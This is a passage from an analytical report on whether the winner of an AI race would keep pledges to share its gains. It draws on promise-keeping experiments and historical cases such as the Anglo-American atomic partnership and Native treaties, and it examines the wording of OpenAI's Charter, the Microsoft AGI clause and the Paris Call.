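| Situation of the person deciding | Rolled in Jena | Rolled in Rome |
|---|---|---|
| Had made a promise to this recipient | 73% | 74% |
| Had made a promise to someone else, but another person had promised this recipient | 54% | 70% |
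| Had made a promise to someone else, and nobody had promised this recipient | 52% | 59% |
| Had promised nothing and kept the same partner | 52% | 29% |

In Rome, deciders honoured other people's promises almost as often as their own, which suggests that they cared about what the recipient expected. A likely explanation for the difference from Jena is that most of the students there had promised each other the same thing and felt they had an agreement, whereas the promises in Rome went only one way.

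AI pledges can take either form. If the United States and China promised each other to share, they would be like the students in Jena. A company that publishes a charter is more like B in Rome, and may feel bound only for as long as people expect it to deliver. It could spend years persuading them to expect less. More encouragingly, the Rome result suggests that a new chief executive might honour a predecessor's promise if the public still relied on it, whereas in Jena somebody else's promise counted for almost nothing.

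About half of the deciders would have rolled without any promise. In sessions that Vanberg ran without swaps, 51% rolled when the students could not exchange messages and 74% when they could, so exchanging messages changed the decision of roughly one person in four.

A promise that people keep 73% of the time may not be enough to slow a race. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, B promised to give A 2.5 if B won alone, while A could get 2 by racing. If A expects B to keep the promise 73% of the time, holding back is worth only about 1.8 to A, so A races. B would have to promise at least 2.74 to change A's mind. If A expects B to keep the promise less than half the time, even a promise of the whole prize of 4 will not persuade A to hold back.

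### Promises without witnesses

*Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* describes a repeat of Charness and Dufwenberg's experiment with a double-blind procedure, designed to rule out the possibility that the students kept their promises only because the experimenters were watching. The results were statistically indistinguishable from the original ones, which suggests that the motive came from the students themselves. This is encouraging, because a winner of the AI race may also be able to act without anyone seeing. But the students still needed other people's good opinion outside the laboratory, and a winner might not.

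In another variant of the game, some messages never reached A. When the message was lost, 39% of senders who had made a promise were trustworthy, compared with 11% of those who had not. When the message arrived, the figures were 59% and 45%. People may therefore feel bound by a promise that nobody heard, although generous people may also be more willing to make promises.

The wording of a promise also matters. In *Broken Promises* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2008), Bs could send only a ready-made promise or nothing. People behaved much as they did when no messages were possible, so these promises were far less effective than ones Bs had written themselves. A standard pledge that lawyers draft and a whole industry signs may be closer to the ready-made kind.

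The theory of renegotiation predicts that people will reopen a promise whenever they can gain by it. Krupka, Leider and Jiang, in *Renegotiation Behavior and Promise-keeping Norms*, found that people were more reluctant. Most participants in their trust game made promises and largely kept them, even at a cost to themselves. Many never tried to renegotiate, although they had nothing to lose by trying. Having the opportunity to renegotiate made people more trustworthy, and they became even more trustworthy when the other side agreed to new terms. The theory tested in the paper also predicts that a refusal weakens the sense of obligation. People relying on a winner's promise might therefore do better to accept a small, reasonable change than to refuse every request.

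In a different experiment, participants behaved as if honouring an informal agreement was worth about 10% of their total earnings. A winner with the same attitude might keep a pledge to give away a tenth of its wealth but break a pledge to give away half, which would cost five times as much.

### Split or steal

Laboratory stakes are small, but the British television show *Golden Balls* let strangers promise to share a jackpot that averaged £13,416. *Split or Steal?* (van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler, 2012) covers 287 episodes broadcast between 2007 and 2009. At the end of each episode, two finalists talk briefly and then secretly choose to split or steal. If both split, they share the jackpot. If only one steals, that person takes everything, and if both steal, both get nothing.

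Of the 574 finalists, 53% chose to split. The share fell from 73% for jackpots of up to £500 to about 45% as jackpots grew, then stayed roughly level. The largest jackpot was £100,150, and one contestant stole all of it. The levelling off is mildly encouraging, but the range of jackpots is too narrow to support a forecast about someone who could take over much of the world economy.

A few hundred pounds would be a large sum in most experiments, but on the show it looked small next to what contestants might have been playing for. Van den Assem and colleagues call this the "big peanuts" phenomenon and suggest that contestants preferred to look good on camera when the money seemed trivial. A very rich winner might likewise think of a few trillion dollars as peanuts and give the money away for the sake of its image. This fits the earlier point that abundance helps mainly with pledges of a fixed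 sum.

Just over half of the finalists explicitly promised to split, and those who did were about 31 percentage points more likely to split than the others. Van den Assem and colleagues do not claim that the promises caused the difference, since people who already meant to split may simply have said so. Contestants did not seem to rely on their opponents' promises, and were if anything slightly less likely to split with someone who had made one. This is discouraging for an honest AI developer, whose pledge can't slow the race unless its rivals act on it.

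Belot and colleagues, whose work van den Assem and colleagues discuss, studied a similar Dutch show and found that contestants who volunteered a promise were more likely to cooperate, while those who promised because the host asked were not. Governments and journalists may therefore learn less from pledges they press AI companies to make than from those the companies volunteer.

Belot and colleagues also asked people to watch clips from the Dutch show and estimate how likely each contestant was to cooperate. On average, their estimates were only seven percentage points higher for contestants who cooperated than for those who did not. In the earlier example based on Gauthier's theory, honesty was the better policy only if rivals judged a developer's sincerity correctly more than 78% of the time, and these viewers seem to have been much less accurate than that.

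Grudges affected contestants' choices as well. In *Golden Balls*, the 28 finalists whose opponent had earlier tried to vote them off the show were about 21 percentage points less likely to split. Similarly, if a country tries to sabotage a rival's AI project and the rival wins anyway, the rival might be less willing to share. Contestants did not punish opponents who had lied about their hidden balls in earlier rounds, perhaps because they saw lying as part of the game. AI developers could come to see grand promises the same way.

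### What happened when people gained power

Each finalist in *Golden Balls* could steal from the other, but a winner with a decisive strategic advantage would decide alone. *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, 2015) studied that kind of control on a small scale. The researchers randomly chose 162 of 478 Swiss business students to be leaders, who alone decided what they and their followers would earn.

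A leader with one follower started with 220 points and the follower with 190. The leader could change nothing, give up 10 points to give the follower 20 more, or gain 50 by taking 60 from the follower. Some leaders could also gain 150 by taking 180. Others had three followers instead of one, and any loss fell on the three together. The table shows the estimated chance that a leader would take points from the followers.

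| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| **One follower** | 39% | 59% |
| **Three followers** | 61% | 78% |

The most powerful leaders were thus twice as likely to take points as the least powerful. However, the fourth option also tripled the largest reward for selfishness. Some leaders may already have been willing to exploit their followers for a large enough reward, which would be closer to strategic reneging than to value drift. The extra followers did not increase the reward, but they reduced each follower's loss from 60 points to 20, which may have made the loss easier to ignore. The winner of an AI race would face both temptations, because it could gain an enormous amount by breaking its pledge, and the loss would be spread across billions of people.

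The second experiment more closely resembles a pledge made before a race. Before anyone knew who would lead, Bendahan and colleagues asked the participants what a responsible leader should do. Only about 3% approved of taking points from a follower, and the experimenters announced this result to everyone. They then appointed 168 leaders, each of whom made 15 decisions. After the first five decisions, 72 of the leaders got two more followers, and after the next five they also got the more lucrative option.

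Most leaders had rejected the selfish choice beforehand. During the last ten decisions, 47% of those whose power stayed the same never made that choice, compared with 19% of those who gained power. These leaders had stated a principle without promising anyone that they would follow it, and the experiments in Jena and Rome suggest that a promise might have restrained more of them. Still, most of them broke the principle even though they had stated it in advance and knew that nearly everyone agreed with it.

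Bendahan and colleagues had expected honest people to resist the effect of power. Leaders who scored high on a personality test for honesty behaved better at the start, but there was no sign that gaining power corrupted them less. The experiment may have been too small to detect a modest protective effect. Power had a stronger effect on leaders with high testosterone, but those with low testosterone also became more selfish.

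Other research suggests that character can affect how people use power. DeCelles and colleagues, whom Bendahan and colleagues cite, found in 2012 that people with a weak moral identity were more prone to act selfishly when they had power. Moral identity is how important being moral is to a person's sense of who they are. It differs from honesty, so both results could be correct. If a strong moral identity does protect against selfish uses of power, companies and voters could reduce the risk by choosing leaders who have one, provided they could tell which candidates were sincere.

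A basic weakness of much research on power is that the participants had no real power. Experimenters often asked them to imagine being powerful or to remember a time when they were, and Bendahan and colleagues warn that such instructions can hint at how participants are supposed to behave. A famous experiment reported that holding an expansive "power pose" for a couple of minutes raised people's testosterone and made them take more risks. When Ranehill and colleagues repeated it in 2015 with 200 people, the poses made participants feel more powerful but did not change their hormones or their willingness to take risks. Experiments that give people real power over money are therefore a better guide than those that only make people feel powerful.

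No experiment has given anyone the permanence or impunity of a decisive strategic advantage. The leaders in Bendahan and colleagues' second experiment earned between $35 and $98. They could not change the rules or remain in charge afterwards, and the experimenters ensured that followers received whatever the leaders had left them. A real winner might be more careful than a student playing a game, because the harm would be real. But giving leaders an extra way to enrich themselves made them more selfish, so it seems safer to take dangerous options away from a winner than to trust the winner not to use them.

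### Acting out an AI race

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing exercise in which people play the governments and companies in an AI race. Its facilitators, who had run 43 games over four years, reported in 2024 that players often made international agreements, and that challenges to the robustness of those agreements also came up repeatedly. These are the facilitators' impressions, so they can't be used to estimate what proportion of promises a winner would keep. Players also risk very little by breaking an agreement, and some may do it to make the game more exciting.

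Organisers could test pledges more directly by having the players in some games promise what they would do with a decisive lead. They would have to continue the game after someone gained one, and pay players according to the result so that keeping a promise cost them money. They could then compare these games with others in which nobody promised anything, to see whether the pledges made any difference.

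## Historical cases of promises made before a shift in power

Historical cases involve much larger stakes than laboratory experiments, but their causes are harder to separate. The closest precedent for an AI race is the development of the atomic bomb. Britain and the United States promised each other a lasting partnership while they were developing it, but by the end of the Second World War only the United States could build one.

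### Britain's share of the bomb

In the summer of 1941, Britain was ahead of the United States in atomic bomb research. According to Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*, British scientists had worked out the steps needed to make a uranium bomb, while American research still lacked urgency. When President Roosevelt proposed a joint project, the British showed no enthusiasm. Churchill's scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, had warned that any country with a plant for enriching uranium could "dictate terms" to all the others, and he did not want Britain to be at the mercy of even a trusted friend.

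A year later Britain lacked the steel and skilled workers to build even a pilot plant, and the Americans had begun the Manhattan Project. The minister in charge of the British project called its early research "a dwindling asset". The Americans were now reluctant to share. Roosevelt agreed to honour earlier promises of access, but according to the International Churchill Society (2013), he had still not done so when he and Churchill met in Quebec in August 1943.

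In 1943, Roosevelt and Churchill signed a secret agreement in Quebec (Atomic Archive, *Quebec Agreement*, 1943). In September 1944, at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, they added an aide-mémoire, a short record of what they had agreed in conversation. It committed them to full collaboration for military and commercial purposes after Japan's defeat, "unless and until terminated by joint agreement".

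When the war ended, American officials told the British that they had to stop supplying information until the governments had made new arrangements. In November 1945 President Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers, Clement Attlee and Mackenzie King, signed a memorandum in favour of "full and effective cooperation". According to *Control of Atomic Weapons*, an extract from Truman's memoirs, he told Attlee five months later that the memorandum did not oblige the United States to help Britain build a plant, and that he would not have signed it if anyone had told him it did. On 1 August 1946 he signed the McMahon Act, under which passing on restricted nuclear data could carry the death penalty.

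| What the leaders had promised | How clear the promise was | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country would use the bomb on others without the other's consent | Clear | Britain gave up its right of consent in January 1948 |
| They would exchange scientific research | Fairly clear | Congress restricted the exchange in 1946, and the governments restored part of it in 1948 |
| They would exchange designs for large plants | Vague, and tied to finishing the wartime project | The United States refused |
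| Collaboration would continue after the war until both agreed to end it | Clear about how it could end, vague about what it included | The United States stopped most of it on its own |

### Why the promise failed

The Quebec Agreement's loose wording gave Truman a respectable argument for withholding plant designs. It left information about large plants to "ad hoc arrangements" that would help finish the bomb quickly, and Churchill had let the President decide what commercial benefits Britain would get after the war. Attlee answered that these clauses did not rule out sharing plant designs, and that British scientists had helped the Americans believing they would get the results. He also asked Mackenzie King to support his reading. Acheson (1946) reported in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State (Acheson) to President Truman* that King avoided taking sides. King's embassy said only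 that Canada had told the Americans everything about its own work, and that an American official was permanently stationed at its Chalk River plant.

Clear promises fared little better than vague ones. The Hyde Park aide-mémoire barred either country from ending the collaboration alone. The consent clause in the Quebec Agreement was also clear, but by November 1947 the State Department wanted to scrap it.

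Secrecy did more damage to the Hyde Park promise. Brown writes that Roosevelt never disclosed it to any member of his government. After he died, American officials had no authenticated copy and, according to an editor's note to Churchill's *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*, had to ask the British for a photograph of it. On the British side, Churchill more or less accepts in Hansard (1954), the record of debates in Parliament, that he had not told his own War Cabinet the details of the Quebec Agreement.

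Senator Brien McMahon had not seen that agreement either when he introduced his bill. Churchill showed it to him in January 1952 and later told Parliament, as Hansard records, that McMahon had replied, "If we had seen this agreement there would have been no MacMahon Act." McMahon was dead by then, and Churchill was using the story to blame Attlee for the loss of the partnership. In his more cautious public statement, McMahon regretted that his committee had not known about the agreements and suggested that Congress might now rethink the matter.

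Other senators reacted differently to the news. Forrestal's *Memorandum of Conversation* describes a November 1947 meeting with two senators who had known about the consent clause for some time. The State Department told them it wanted to remove the clause and obtain most of Britain's uranium. One of them, Arthur Vandenberg, warned that he would propose conditions on long-term aid to Britain if the department failed. McMahon's colleagues might have been more generous in 1946, when the wartime alliance was fresh. But Truman refused Attlee's request before the Act became law, so secrecy in Congress cannot explain his refusal.

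Succession was another cause, because Roosevelt and Churchill had both left office by the end of July 1945 and their successors inherited promises that depended heavily on the two men's friendship. Roosevelt might have felt bound by the Hyde Park aide-mémoire if he had lived. But he had been slow to keep his earlier promises, and Truman himself had signed the memorandum he interpreted so narrowly in 1946.

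Changing incentives explain more of what happened. Each country wanted to share when it was behind and became reluctant when it was ahead. Attlee complained that the Americans were still happy to cooperate on raw materials, where they were the ones who gained.

Those raw materials were also Britain's best source of outside leverage. Arneson, in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, explains that from July 1946 the two countries split new uranium ore equally. Britain soon had far more than it could use, while the American programme ran short. In January 1948 a new agreement replaced the one from Quebec. The United States then got most of the new ore, and British stocks fell to what current projects needed. In return, Britain could receive information in nine areas, but only as far as American law allowed. Arneson later acknowledged that the Americans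 were sharing less than Britain would have liked. Britain had given up uranium it could not easily get back in exchange for cooperation that the United States could reduce at any time.

The United States also had unselfish reasons for caution. Officials worried about plutonium plants in Britain, which was so exposed to attack, and feared that a private deal would undermine talks at the United Nations about controlling atomic energy. They were also right to worry about spies, since the physicists Alan Nunn May and Klaus Fuchs, who had both worked on the wartime project, had passed secrets to the Soviet Union. Donald Maclean, the diplomat who informed the joint committee that Britain intended to build atomic weapons, had done the same. According to a State Department record of talks in 1951, the administration had twice been about to ask Congress to relax the McMahon Act when a spy case intervened.

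It is hard to tell how much of the refusal was strategic reneging, because a government that wanted to keep its monopoly would have behaved much like one that feared leaks. Bevin, the British foreign secretary, said in 1947 that people in Britain felt the Americans had not observed the wartime arrangements, as Douglas reported in *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Douglas) to the Secretary of State*.

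### How Britain got the partnership back

Bevin had already helped persuade a secret meeting of ministers that Britain needed its own bomb, because it "could not afford to acquiesce in an American monopoly". Britain tested an atomic bomb in October 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in November 1957. In July 1958 Britain and the United States signed the agreement on nuclear weapons that Britain had wanted since the war.

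Under American law, Britain had to make progress on atomic weapons by itself before it could receive American help. The statute, published by GovInfo, allows the President to share weapons data with another country only if that country "has made substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons". The UK government's *Co-operation on the Uses of Atomic Energy for Mutual Defence Purposes* (1958) notes in its opening lines that both countries had made such progress.

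Yet the 1952 test did not restore the partnership. Brown gives much of the credit for its later revival to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite launched in October 1957, which made American leaders feel suddenly vulnerable. Within days, the new prime minister, Harold Macmillan, wrote to Eisenhower to suggest pooling their efforts against the Russians. The British hydrogen bomb followed a few weeks later. Both events made Britain more useful to the United States, and they came too close together to tell which mattered more.

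The 1958 agreement also required less trust than the wartime promises. Each country decides whether sharing information would serve its security, and either could end the exchange after ten years with a year's notice. The two governments have kept renewing it. The stronger side can easily keep a promise it can adjust so freely, but such a promise gives the weaker side little protection if the stronger side loses interest.

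A country that loses an AI race might not be able to recover as Britain did. Britain had scientists who had worked on the American bomb, and the United States did not try to stop its ally from building one. A winner with a decisive strategic advantage could prevent others from catching up, and it would have more reason to do so if it had just broken a promise to them.

### English kings and their creditors

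The English Crown is the standard example of a ruler that became more trustworthy as a borrower by giving up power. In 1672 Charles II stopped paying many of his lenders, who had no effective way to force him to. After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, Parliament replaced Charles's brother, James II, with William and Mary and took firmer control of taxes and spending. Judges later gained protection from dismissal by the king.

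North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, argued that these changes made the government's promises to repay credible. The king needed Parliament's consent for new taxes, and many of its members belonged to the class that lent him money. He had also just seen Parliament replace a king. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, and the interest rate on new long-term loans fell from 14% in the early 1690s to between 6% and 8% by the end of the decade. Lenders apparently now considered the government a safer borrower.

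Later work casts doubt on how quickly this happened. *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt* (Sussman and Yafeh, 2006) found that British interest rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after the revolution. They rose in wartime and moved with Dutch rates, which suggests that lenders were reacting to events across Europe as well as to the British constitution. The economic historian Gregory Clark looked at private investments, such as farmland, and found no sign that 1688 had made property more secure. The political scientist David Stasavage found that the government could borrow more cheaply when the Whigs controlled Parliament, because their supporters included many of its creditors.

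Stasavage's finding supports giving a veto to people who would be harmed if the promise were broken. Sussman and Yafeh's finding is more troubling for AI, because a pledge can slow a race only if rivals believe it while the race is under way. A company that handed real control to outsiders might have to wait decades before rivals fully trusted its pledge, and some developers expect transformative AI within a few years. The English government also kept needing new loans to fight wars, which gave it a continuing reason to repay its debts. An AI winner might have no similar reason to keep its promises.

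### Votes instead of promises

In nineteenth-century Europe, ruling elites repeatedly gave the vote to people who were likely to tax them. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) explains this as a solution to a commitment problem. When the poor threaten to revolt, the rich can offer them money, but once the unrest ends the rich have no reason to keep paying. The poor expect this and may revolt while they can. The rich therefore give them the vote, which lets them keep demanding a share after the threat has passed.

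Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rich will pay at most 10 a year, and only in years when a revolt threatens. A successful revolution would be worth 50 to the poor, who discount the future with δ = 0.9, as in the earlier examples.

| What the rich offer | Chance of a threat in each future year | Value to the poor | Enough to prevent a revolution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A promise to share | 10% | 19 | No |
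| A promise to share | 80% | 82 | Yes |
| The vote, which secures 10 every year | Any | 100 | Yes |

The middle row shows that promises can work if the threat is nearly constant. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why the German government introduced social insurance without giving workers much real power while a strong socialist movement kept up the pressure. People who now have leverage over AI developers are more like the poor in the top row, and their position may be even worse if the chance of threatening the winner eventually falls to zero. They would do better to ask for votes or shares now than for payments later.

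Some evidence supports the theory. *Workers of the World, Unite!* (Aidt and Jensen, 2014) found that European countries were more likely to extend the vote after revolutions had broken out elsewhere. But fear was probably not the only motive. *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (Lizzeri and Persico, 2004) argues that many members of the British elite wanted a larger electorate regardless of any threat, because politicians would then have to provide public goods, such as clean water, instead of buying the support of a few.

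Voting rights also depend on someone with enough power to protect them. Black men in the American South gained the vote after the Civil War, while federal troops occupied the region. Once the federal government stopped protecting them, Southern states used violence, poll taxes and literacy tests to take the vote away, and most Black Southerners could not vote again until the 1960s. If an AI winner transferred power to people it could later disarm, they might lose that power in the same way.

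### Treaties with Native nations

The United States made hundreds of treaties with Native nations as it expanded across the continent. The country was weak in its early years, and many of those nations could fight it effectively or ally with its European rivals. By the end of the nineteenth century, they could no longer do either.

Spirling (2012), in *U.S. Treaty Making with American Indians*, used a computer analysis of the treaties' wording to measure how harsh their terms were, and found that they grew harsher over the century. Congress ended the President's power to make treaties with Native nations in 1871, but this made little difference to later agreements. The growing economic and military power of the United States explained the trend much better. The bargaining formula predicts this trend when one side's fallback keeps improving, and the terms grew harsher even in agreements that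 both sides signed.

The United States also broke treaties already in force. In the Medicine Lodge treaty of 1867, it promised the Kiowa and Comanche that nobody could take more of their reservation unless three-quarters of the adult men living there signed an agreement. In theory this was a strong safeguard, because it gave a veto to a large group who would all lose by giving up land. In 1892 federal commissioners collected signatures for a sale. The Kiowa leader Lone Wolf and others protested that the commissioners had used fraud and had too few signatures, but Congress approved a revised version of the deal in 1900 anyway.

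Lone Wolf sued the Secretary of the Interior, Ethan Hitchcock. In *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had the power to override treaties with Native nations. It declined to investigate the allegations of fraud and presumed that Congress had acted in "perfect good faith". The government had already opened the land to settlers in 1901, while the case was still in the courts. The treaty required many people's consent, but the United States, the other party to the treaty, could waive this requirement through Congress.

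Courts have since enforced some of these promises. In 1877 Congress took the Black Hills from the Sioux in breach of an 1868 treaty, which also required three-quarters of the tribe's adult men to consent before any of the land could be given up. The Supreme Court upheld an award of about $105 million to the Sioux in 1980, but they refused the money because they wanted the land. The award also came a century too late to deter the people who broke the treaty. In *McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020), the Court held that the Muscogee reservation still existed for the purposes of criminal law because Congress had never clearly abolished it, though the Court agreed that Congress had the power to do so.

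These breaches show that a democratic government with independent courts can break its promises to outsiders for generations. Racism and the demand for land made the breaches more likely, so other powerful governments might not behave the same way. Many Native people were not American citizens until 1924 and could not vote out the politicians who took their land. People in other countries would also be unable to vote out American politicians if an American company or the American government won the AI race.

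### Billionaires who promised to give

Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett started the Giving Pledge in 2010. Its signers promise to give away most of their wealth during their lives or in their wills. The organisers describe it as a moral commitment, not a legal contract, so it is a good example of an unenforceable promise to share a windfall.

*The Giving Pledge at 15* (2025), a report by the left-wing Institute for Policy Studies, found that 32 of the 57 American individuals and couples who signed in the first year were still billionaires. Their combined wealth had grown by 283% since 2010, or by 166% after inflation. Laura and John Arnold were the only living original signers the report found to have given away at least half of their fortune. It also found that eight of 22 American signers who had died had kept the pledge. About 80% of what the original signers had given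 went to private foundations, which donors can often control.

The Giving Pledge called the report misleading, saying it used incomplete data and left out important kinds of giving. The institute's count also cannot show that living signers have broken their word, because they can still leave their money to charity when they die. The figure for signers who have died is more worrying because they ran out of time to give, though 22 people is a small sample and their estates may have been hard for outsiders to value.

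The growth of these fortunes shows why postponing is tempting. An increase of 283% over 15 years is about 9.4% a year, even after the signers' giving. To stop their wealth growing, they would have had to give away roughly another 9% of it every year. An AI founder whose company was growing much faster could give away record sums and still fall further behind on a promise to give away half. With no deadline before death, the kind of donor Strotz described can also keep intending to give next year.

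### A general who went home

George Washington is a famous example of a winner who gave up power. When he took command of the American army in 1775, he told New York's provincial congress that soldiers were still citizens and would gladly return to private life after the war. In 1783 many of his officers were angry because Congress had not paid them, and some circulated a call to defy it. Washington talked them out of it. That December he resigned his commission before Congress in Annapolis.

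No court or rival army forced George Washington to give up his command, so his own values seem to have mattered a great deal. He cared intensely about his reputation and admired Cincinnatus, the Roman who was said to have left his farm to save the state and then gone back to farming. Oliver Cromwell was in a roughly similar position in 1653 and used his soldiers to shut down the English Parliament.

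Washington might well have failed if he had tried to seize power. Most of his army had already gone home, the rest was small and badly paid, and the states had their own militias. His restraint is good evidence that some leaders keep a promise to give up power when breaking it looks possible, but weaker evidence about leaders who know that they would succeed. He also had to give up power only once, whereas an AI winner would have to show restraint for as long as its advantage lasted.

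### Which promises people remember

We cannot estimate from these cases how often winners keep their word. Historians write more about betrayals than about obligations that officials met. The Quebec Agreement required the Americans to obtain Britain's consent before using the bomb against Japan, and they did so in July 1945, but this is much less famous than the McMahon Act. Unusual acts of restraint also become famous, which is partly why Washington's is so well known. The record also omits promises that nobody made because nobody would have believed them.

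Estimates of how often states honour military alliances depend heavily on what is counted as a broken promise. In 1980 the political scientist Alan Sabrosky estimated that states had honoured their alliances in only 27% of wars. *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (Leeds, Long and Mitchell, 2000) examined what each treaty required and found that allies had complied about 75% of the time. In many supposed betrayals, the ally had never promised to fight.

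That higher figure is still not a forecast for AI. *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (Leeds 2003) found that states were more likely to break an alliance if their power or political institutions had changed since they signed it, and that major powers were more likely to do so than minor ones. A winner of the AI race would be a major power whose strength had changed enormously, so it would fall into both of the higher-risk groups.

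No past winner has been free of all constraint, either. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years and did not use them to rule the world, but it had few bombs at first, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Europe in reply. In 1946 the United States offered to scrap its bombs, but only after an international agency controlled uranium mines and enrichment plants everywhere. The Soviet Union would have had to give up its own chance of a bomb first and then trust the Americans to keep their word. It rejected the plan and tested a bomb in 1949.

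## Vague and incomplete wording in AI pledges

The Quebec Agreement left plant designs to later arrangements, which gave Truman room to refuse them. AI pledges leave far more open. Economists call an agreement incomplete if it doesn't settle what the parties must do in every possible event. An agreement may omit an event because nobody thought of it, or because the parties foresaw it but could not describe it well enough for a judge to recognise it.

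Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued in 1986 that when a contract does not cover an event, whoever owns the relevant asset decides what to do with it. If a baker rents an oven on weekdays and the contract does not mention Sundays, the oven's owner decides about Sundays. Hart and John Moore showed in 1990 that this can discourage people from investing in work that depends on someone else's asset. The baker has little reason to develop a special Sunday cake, because the owner could demand most of the profit for use of the oven.

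The winner of an AI race controls the most capable AI system, the asset that matters most, so it decides whatever its pledge left open. Suppose a rival would lose 30 by holding back and, as in the earlier bargaining example, expects 50 if the pledge covers what happens and 5 if it does not. Even if the rival fully trusts the winner to keep the pledge as written, it will hold back only if it thinks the chance of something happening that the pledge does not cover is below about 44%.

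### OpenAI's promise to stop and help

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a rival if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be that the rival has a "better-than-even chance of success" within two years.

The words "typical" and "might" make this numerical condition only an example, not a rule. The Charter does not name anyone to estimate the chance, and two well-informed people could estimate it at 40% and 60% for the same laboratory. It is also unclear whether "success" means building AGI or building it safely.

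To accept that its promise applied, OpenAI would have to agree that the other project had the right values, took safety seriously, was close to AGI and was ahead. Suppose all four are true, but OpenAI has an independent 30% chance of sincerely disagreeing with each. It would then accept that the promise applied only 24% of the time. A company that wanted to keep competing would need to dispute only one of the four.

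If OpenAI accepted that the promise applied, it would still have to decide what stopping meant. ChatGPT did not exist when OpenAI made the promise in 2018. Today OpenAI could stop training new models but keep serving its customers, or it could close the business. The other project would also have to agree to the terms of any help, so OpenAI could offer terms it expected the project to refuse.

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* listed the clause, along with the cap on investors' returns, as part of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. The principles that Altman published in April 2026 leave it out, as Desmarais (2026) noted in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*. Altman wrote instead that OpenAI expects periods when it will need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further.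 A company can collaborate in this way without letting anyone else take the lead.

Altman also promised to be open about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change, but he did not explain this omission. He did not withdraw the Charter either, and it reportedly stayed on OpenAI's website. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed OpenAI's original restructuring plans, lists the promise, along with the rest of the Charter, as having survived the restructuring.

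Whether the promise still has any force may also depend on what counts as a safety or security decision. Under agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI's directors must consider only its mission when they make such decisions, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). The nonprofit that controls the company has sole authority over these decisions, but Fortune (2026) points out that the company's articles of incorporation do not define them. The directors could consider what helping a rival would cost shareholders if that were classified as a commercial decision but not if it were classified as a safety decision, so whoever classifies it could determine the outcome.

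### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft also depended on the arrival of AGI, but here both sides had billions of dollars at stake. According to The Daily Star's *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, and OpenAI insisted on a cut-off once it achieved AGI. The table follows the history in Willison (2026), *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

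| Date | How the parties would know that AGI had arrived | What would change for Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | No test in the public announcement | It had a licence only for "pre-AGI" technology |
| 2023 agreement, reported in 2024 | OpenAI's systems could earn the maximum profit owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion | It would lose its commercial rights to later technology |
| October 2025 | OpenAI would declare it and an expert panel would check | It would lose its exclusive rights and its share of revenue, but keep access to models until 2032 |
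| April 2026 | No test | Apparently nothing |

At first OpenAI had the final say, stating that its board "determines when we've attained AGI" (quoted in CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft*). Microsoft had reason to worry, because the board could free OpenAI from a contract by declaring its latest model AGI. But the clause could also have protected the public. In 2023 the columnist Matt Levine imagined OpenAI building a superintelligence, paying its investors their capped returns and going back to working for humanity, leaving the investors with no legal recourse.

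The $100 billion test was easier to apply than the Charter's definition, but it measured potential profit rather than capability. A company could build AGI and fail to make money from it, perhaps because competitors sold similar systems cheaply, or earn $100 billion from systems that fell well short of AGI. The test still left room for dispute, because the systems only had to be able to generate the profit, which someone would have had to forecast.

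Under the terms OpenAI (2025) announced, Microsoft's share of revenue would end when an outside panel verified AGI, which gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to want a check. The panel was a better answer to this conflict of interest, but it could not act until OpenAI made a declaration, and the announcement did not say who would choose its members.

In October 2025, six months before commentators declared the AGI clause dead, Microsoft secured rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032. Most importantly, these rights included models built after AGI. The public thereby lost the protection of the original clause, which would have left those models outside Microsoft's licence and under the nonprofit's control.

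In April 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a cap. Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026) both take the phrase about technology progress to mean the AGI clause is gone. This is the natural reading, but the announcement does not mention Microsoft's separate rights to OpenAI's research methods, some of which had also depended on the panel.

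Dates suited OpenAI and Microsoft because nobody can dispute whether 2030 has arrived. But a date isn't tied to what AI can do. A promise to share profits from 2035 onwards could be clear and still come too late for anyone who lost everything in 2031. The two companies could also switch to dates without asking the people the Charter was supposed to benefit.

### Qualifiers in the Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which governments and AI companies signed on 9 November 2026, concerns safety during development and does not commit a winner to share anything. But its wording shows how signers can limit their commitments. In Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers promise to support testing by independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and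 arrangements". A developer that rarely lets outsiders test its models could argue that this wording allows it to carry on as before.

Developers also commit to mechanisms that can shut down models "within their control", including during training. They must have an off switch, but the text does not say when to use it. A company that lets people download its models cannot switch off the copies. The signers agree to publish the "non-sensitive" findings of their evaluations without saying who decides what is sensitive. On sharing warnings about serious incidents, they recognise the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help", which does not commit them to creating one.

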